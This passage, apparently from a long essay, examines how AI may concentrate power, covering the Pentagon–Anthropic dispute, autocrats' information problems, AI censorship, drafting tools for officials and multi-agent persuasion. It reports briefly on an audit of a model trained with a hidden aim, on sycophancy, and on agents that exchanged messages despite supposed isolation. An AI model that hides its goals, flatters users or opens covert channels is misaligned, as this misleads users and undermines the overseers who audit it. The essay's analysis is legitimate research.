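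Open models, which anyone can download, make it harder for one company to control access to AI, but users still need hardware to run them. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, controlled more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A newspaper might run one copy of a free model to read a budget that the finance ministry had used thousands of copies to write. The newspaper's copy could still find the important error, but it would have to search through the work of thousands.

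Sceptics have good reasons to doubt the more extreme predictions. AI progress may slow down, or the advantage of being first may be brief. Voters, journalists and wealthy people outside the AI industry all stand to lose, and those who hold power now will try hard to keep it. Hadshar acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stayed at today's level.

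Researchers also disagree about timing. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2116. The two questions are similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers are not very reliable. A government also would not have to automate every job to do without the people who might have stopped it. It may need only enough loyal machines in the army and a few key offices.

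### Rules, audits and shared access

Some developers now train their models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids the model to help anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic reasoned that such attempts have always needed the cooperation of many people, and asked Claude to think of itself as one of those people and refuse, even if the request came from Anthropic. By late 2025, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, ruled out uses such as mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic life.

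The companies set these rules and can change them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and allows that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model can also refuse only what it can detect, and it may be given too small a part of a plan to detect the plan's purpose. In the same way, al-Mansur's chamberlain equipped Ma'n for his journey to Yemen without knowing that Ma'n was going there to arrest the governor.

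Outsiders could check whether a company has followed its rules, but only with enough access. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, without access to its internal workings or training data.

In practice, companies still set most of the terms. Wijk and his colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI, which could redact their report. They wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong edition accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the same access as the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR has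 called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. It does not require outside audits, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers mass casualties and very large financial losses but not seizures of power.

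Giving other institutions access to the best AI systems is still mostly a proposal. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing capabilities widely when this is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Thousands of congressional staff began receiving an ordinary commercial assistant in 2025, but this does not give them a right to use the most capable systems an executive agency has. A court also has little use for a powerful model if a ministry withholds the records to be examined.

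Each of these measures can shift power to someone else. Stricter government oversight, for example, makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. A 2026 dispute over what the American military could do with Claude illustrated this problem.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

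When talks failed, the government did more than switch suppliers. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from any business with it, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials had previously used this label only for foreign adversaries (background in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology.

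The Pentagon could not quickly stop using Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March report that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the armed forces were still using it in the bombing campaign against Iran. Anthropic had real authority for a time because the Pentagon depended on its product, much as a caliph could depend on a governor he no longer trusted.

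The Pentagon has a serious case. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, while a company answers mainly to its owners. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A company that could veto military operations would also hold concentrated power. But the law may permit things that many citizens would want someone to refuse, and a government that automates its staff will have fewer people inside it who can refuse them.

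Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked one supply-risk designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. But she found that Anthropic had no hidden access to Claude once it was running in military systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

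On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this designation covers interference by "any person", whereas the law Lin considered concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never touched the model after delivery. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block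 US Supply-Risk Label*.

Under the majority's reasoning, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain orders may give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it. This would weaken developers' rules against seizures of power where they matter most. Competition makes the problem worse because a government buying AI needs only one company to agree, whereas an official collecting a citizen's records from several separate offices needs every office to cooperate. If five companies can supply a suitable model and each independently has an even chance of refusing a particular use, all five will refuse only one time in 32.

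The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's order still blocks the broader ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had appeared by 4 December.

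The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that his department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to a report reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These cover a much wider range of uses than the two Anthropic had refused in the negotiations.

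## Whether the centre can trust its own information, 2009 to 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether an AI system would carry out its user's orders. But even a ruler with perfectly obedient officials and machines will give bad orders if his information is wrong, and what he does to stay in power often makes his information worse. For example, a reporter who writes that a governor is stealing tells the ruler something the governor would have left out of his own report, but she also tells the public, who may blame the ruler. If he silences her to keep the public from finding out, he also learns less about his own officials.

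### Why some autocrats tolerate journalists

The economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in "Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media" (2009). In their account, officials work better when the ruler can find out how well they are doing. He could send the secret police to check, but they may make a deal with the officials. A free press is harder to bribe because its information comes from so many people. But citizens then learn the same things as the ruler, and they may revolt if the news is bad enough.

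His choice depends on where his money comes from. A badly run province pays less tax, but an oil field produces about as much under a bad governor as under a good one. A revolt would cost him both kinds of income. Suppose that with a free press he collects 40 a year in taxes and has an 85 per cent chance of keeping power, while with censorship he collects 25 and has a 95 per cent chance. His expected income is then:

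| Oil income | With a free press | With censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 24 |
| 50 | 77 | 71 |
| 100 | 119 | 119 |
| 200 | 204 | 214 |

With these invented numbers, he prefers a free press until oil brings in a little over 100.

Egorov and his colleagues tested the prediction by following many countries over several years. As a country's oil wealth grew, its media became less free, especially in non-democracies. This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that rulers were thinking about their officials, since an oil boom also gives a ruler money to buy newspapers. There is separate evidence that openness is dangerous for rulers. According to *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026), James Hollyer and colleagues found in 2015 that publishing credible economic data can help people in autocracies organise mass protests.

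A ruler can try to get the information without the danger by letting people complain but not organise. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected Chinese social media posts before the censors could remove them. They reported in 2013 that the censors removed posts that might bring people together for a protest or other joint action, but were no more likely to remove even harsh criticism of the government than other posts. In the terms used for governors and captains, the censors cut lateral information and left much of the upward information alone. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) studied 13.2 billion posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and found that accusations of corruption helped predict which officials would later face charges. Both studies use data from 2013 or earlier, so they may describe a more tolerant period than the present.

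Repression can also make a ruler's information worse over time. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, which makes a serious mistake more likely. By the time he makes it, the people who know better have no chance to stop him.

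### A censor that learns from censored posts

The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI would solve this problem for autocrats. Twentieth-century dictatorships suffered from trying to gather all information in one place, but he thought AI might turn that into an advantage. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace warned that AI could instead reinforce an autocracy's "own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

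They gave two main reasons. Officials falsify figures that affect their careers, and a program that learns from those figures learns the falsehoods too. The program can also reinforce its own mistakes. If it predicts trouble in a district and sends more police there, they will make more arrests, and the program will count those arrests as evidence for its prediction. This happens in democracies too, but there a journalist or a court is more likely to point out the mistake.

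Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes these as claims about what is plausible and credits Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, with testing a similar argument. Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. In his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he reports that AI censors less accurately where there has been more censorship and repression. The loss of accuracy is greater in a crisis, when people say things they had kept to themselves.

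Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, because if people are too frightened to write a particular complaint, even 10 million posts will contain no examples of it. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could write more freely, improved the model considerably. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that text from authoritarian states, shaped by censorship and propaganda, also influences AI built by companies in democracies.

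Yang's experiment tested a censorship tool, though, and a ruler whose tool misses forbidden posts can still understand his country. One reader of Farrell's article objected that the Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 using local reports and human informants, and has never needed especially good data on what people think. The tool Yang tested was also older and simpler than current language models, whose training text comes from all over the world and already includes much of what Weibo users leave out. But users can invent new phrases faster than anyone can retrain a model. Carnegie Endowment (2026) still treats self-censorship and coded language as limits on Chinese AI censorship.

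More recent studies have tested the language models themselves. In "Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models" (2025), Hannah Waight, Yang and colleagues found text from Chinese state media in training data and showed that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused to answer about a third of them, while the American models refused very few.

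An official who asks such a model about unrest in his district may get no answer, or one that repeats the propaganda department's line. This matters more now that many local governments in China have installed DeepSeek's models. But an agency that runs its own copy can retrain it. Neither study shows a leader making a worse decision because of a model's output.

### Measuring without asking anyone

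The best reply to Farrell and his colleagues is that a centre can often get information without asking people. Automatic air monitors gave China's central government pollution figures that mayors had been hiding. Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with the night-time light recorded by satellites, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. A ruler could use the same satellite images to check the growth his provinces report.

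Cameras can also help a regime stay in power without revealing what anyone thinks. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition AI after protests, and that these purchases reduced later protests. It didn't matter that people had censored their posts, because the cameras only had to recognise faces in a crowd.

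*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and the sensing can fail because it is biased, too coarse or too late. A satellite can show that a village has a new clinic but not that the doctor never comes. Similarly, a camera network can deter people from protesting while the ruler remains unaware of their grievance.

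Officials can also use a monitoring system for their own purposes. During the Covid pandemic, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to travel or enter buildings, and a red code meant they might be infected. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in several rural banks tried to reach Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, to protest. City officials had the codes of 1,317 depositors turned red. The central government received false infection data, and the depositors could not deliver their complaint. The scheme became known because the depositors shared their experiences online, and the city punished five officials.

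### Who decides what the minister reads

Even when records are accurate, someone has to choose which ones the centre sees. Niu argues that AI systems are taking over this work and may gain power similar to that of the people who once did it for Chinese emperors.

Imagine a minister who asks an AI system why grain deliveries have fallen. The system has turned each of 5,000 reports into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It retrieves the 20 reports whose lists are closest to that of her question. A clerk's letter about officials seizing seed never mentions deliveries and ranks 300th. The minister will not see the letter and has no way to tell that it exists, even though nobody has suppressed it. The system then summarises the 20 reports and drafts an order for her to sign.

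Training adds another problem. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kinds rated highly. Since people tend to like agreement, models learn to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If the minister mentions that she suspects a drought, the draft is more likely to give drought as the cause.

She could check the draft against the original reports, but this takes time. Suppose she receives 100 drafts in an eight-hour day, and can approve one in a minute or check it properly in half an hour. To get through them all, she can check at most 13 and must approve the other 87 with little or no reading. If the drafts improve, she will find fewer mistakes and have less reason to check.

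Checking is still worthwhile. Niu cites a test of specialised legal research tools that are supposed to base their answers on real documents. The test found false statements in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer submitted a brief with precedents invented by ChatGPT, and the court penalised him. By signing the brief, he had taken responsibility for text he had neither written nor verified.

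It is less clear whether the system gains real authority in these cases, because a search program with careless settings has no aims, unlike Zhao Gao, the Qin chancellor, who wanted something from his emperor. If nobody chose those settings to influence the minister, she has lost control without anyone else gaining it. If the company or office that maintains the system can adjust what she sees, it does gain power, but she cannot tell from her desk which of these has happened.

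Niu suggests that each important draft come with a list of the documents the system retrieved but did not use, and a standard reason for each omission. An auditor could then check whether the system regularly leaves out complaints from villages. The clerk's letter would not have appeared on this list, because the search never retrieved it, so the auditor would also need to run her own, different searches. Niu also proposes forced delays before risky decisions and a written counterargument to every draft.

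### Ten countries and their recorded AI failures

If AI and other digital systems absorb mistakes before outsiders notice them, countries with more digital governments should have fewer publicly known failures. Niu looked for this pattern in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The AI Incident Database, which collects failures reported in the press and other public sources, shows whether a country had at least one recorded incident in a given year. A United Nations index scores each government from 0 to 1 on how much it does online.

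Niu compared each country with itself over time, using the previous year's index score. A rise of 0.1 in the score went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that any incident was recorded. With only ten countries, this estimate is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1. A second statistical method gives a clearer result, but it can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others.

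The number of incidents per person showed no clear link with online government. Niu takes this to mean that digital administration affects whether any failures come to light, but not how many do. But that calculation covers the same 80 country-years as the first, so it seems to include years with no recorded incidents and is weak evidence about the number of incidents in years that had some.

The measures also fit the theory only loosely. The index covers services such as online tax forms, which may involve no AI, while the database includes failures by private companies that no ministry could have hidden. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so half the yearly scores are estimates.

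The main difficulty, which Niu acknowledges, is that the database records only failures that became public. Its count therefore depends on both how many failures occurred and how many were exposed, and even a much larger sample would not change this.

| Country | Actual failures | Share that become public | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| If it becomes safer | 50 | 10% | 5 |
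| If it becomes quieter | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| If it becomes more dangerous and much quieter | 200 | 2.5% | 5 |

Niu cites two scandals as reasons not to assume that quiet governments are safe. The Dutch tax authority used a program that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefits, and wrongly pursued many families for repayment. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated demands for money and left them to prove they did not owe it. Both countries had highly digital governments, and both schemes did harm for years before the government stopped them. But both scandals eventually came out, so they cannot show how common hidden failures are. To find out, auditors would have to check a random sample of automated decisions in each country, whether or not anyone had complained.

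### How officials treat advice from machines

Experiments with officials have produced less alarming results than Niu's theory would suggest. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people in the Netherlands follow an algorithm's advice even when other information suggests it is wrong. Neither members of the public nor 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare scandal, which may have made them unusually careful.

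Other officials seem to use AI advice when it suits them. Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers mostly trusted a recommendation if it matched their own judgement, and that explaining the recommendation made little difference. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave a judge computerised risk scores in randomly chosen cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions about release before trial.

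In all these studies, the official could compare the AI's advice with other information about the case. Niu's minister cannot easily do this, because the system has also selected and summarised the information. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the use of a language model's draft, in which they gave doctors in Pakistan diagnostic suggestions from a language model. Doctors who received deliberately wrong suggestions in half their cases scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who received only correct ones. All the doctors had been trained in using AI and could ignore its suggestions.

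People may also lose the skill they need to catch mistakes. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this problem dependency, because a government that has let its experts go cannot easily take the work back from an AI system. Some early evidence again comes from doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share that found a growth fell from 28 per cent before AI was introduced to 22 per cent afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have contributed to the decline.

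Citizens notice some of this loss of control too. Wuttke and colleagues showed people in Britain descriptions of AI or human officials handling taxes, welfare or bail. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. When the descriptions mentioned that nobody could understand the AI's decisions, challenge them or go back to the old system, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment measured only people's reactions to the descriptions, not whether officials had actually lost control.

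### AI agents that depend on another agent for information

AI agents increasingly work in groups, and one agent may control what the others know. This is Kamenica and Gentzkow's problem of the prosecutor and the judge, except that the agents must learn by trial and error what to say and whom to believe. Yue Lin, Wenhao Li and colleagues studied it in "Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" (2023). In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and gradually does more of whatever earns it a higher score.

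Lin and colleagues identify two difficulties for the agent that sends the information. Its messages change what the others do, and so also change the experience they learn from. The others will also learn to ignore its messages if following them earns less, and the sender will then lose its influence. Lin and colleagues therefore have the sender estimate how a small change in its messages would affect the others' actions and, through them, its own score. They also require the messages to be worth following, as the instructions of Myerson's mediator had to be.

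One of their test cases is a professor who writes letters for students. Suppose 10 of 30 students are strong. The professor earns a point for every student who gets a job, while the recruiter gains a point for hiring a strong student and loses one for hiring a weak student. Like the centre with its lax test of orders, the professor does best by letting some bad cases through, recommending all 10 strong students and 10 of the weak ones. The recruiter hires all 20, so the professor gets 20 points and the recruiter nets zero.

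Two papers from 2025 extend this work to language models. In "Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion", Li and colleagues had language models play both sides, communicating in words instead of numbers, in settings such as recommendation letters and a courtroom. The models reproduced the theory's predictions for simple cases and found workable strategies in longer conversations that the theory doesn't cover.

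In "Information Bargaining", Lin and colleagues let the receiver make commitments too. The recruiter could refuse to read any letters unless the professor recommended only strong students, and each would then get 10 points. Every weak student the professor also recommends moves one point from the recruiter to the professor, so they split the gains equally only if the professor is completely honest. Much of the sender's advantage therefore comes from being the only one who can set terms, and a subordinate who could credibly threaten to stop listening would receive better information.

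Companies already build groups of agents with a central one, though usually for convenience. In June 2025 Anthropic described a system in which a lead agent divides a research question among several others, which search separately and report back. On the company's own test, the system did 90 per cent better than a single agent. Its engineers found that information got lost when everything passed through the lead agent, so they let the others save some of their work directly to files.

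These small games leave out other ways for the receivers to learn. A recruiter who could interview the students would rely less on the professor's letters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a way to exchange messages although they were supposed to be isolated. Agents that can compare what the lead agent has told each of them may start to ignore it, or may act together on what they find out.
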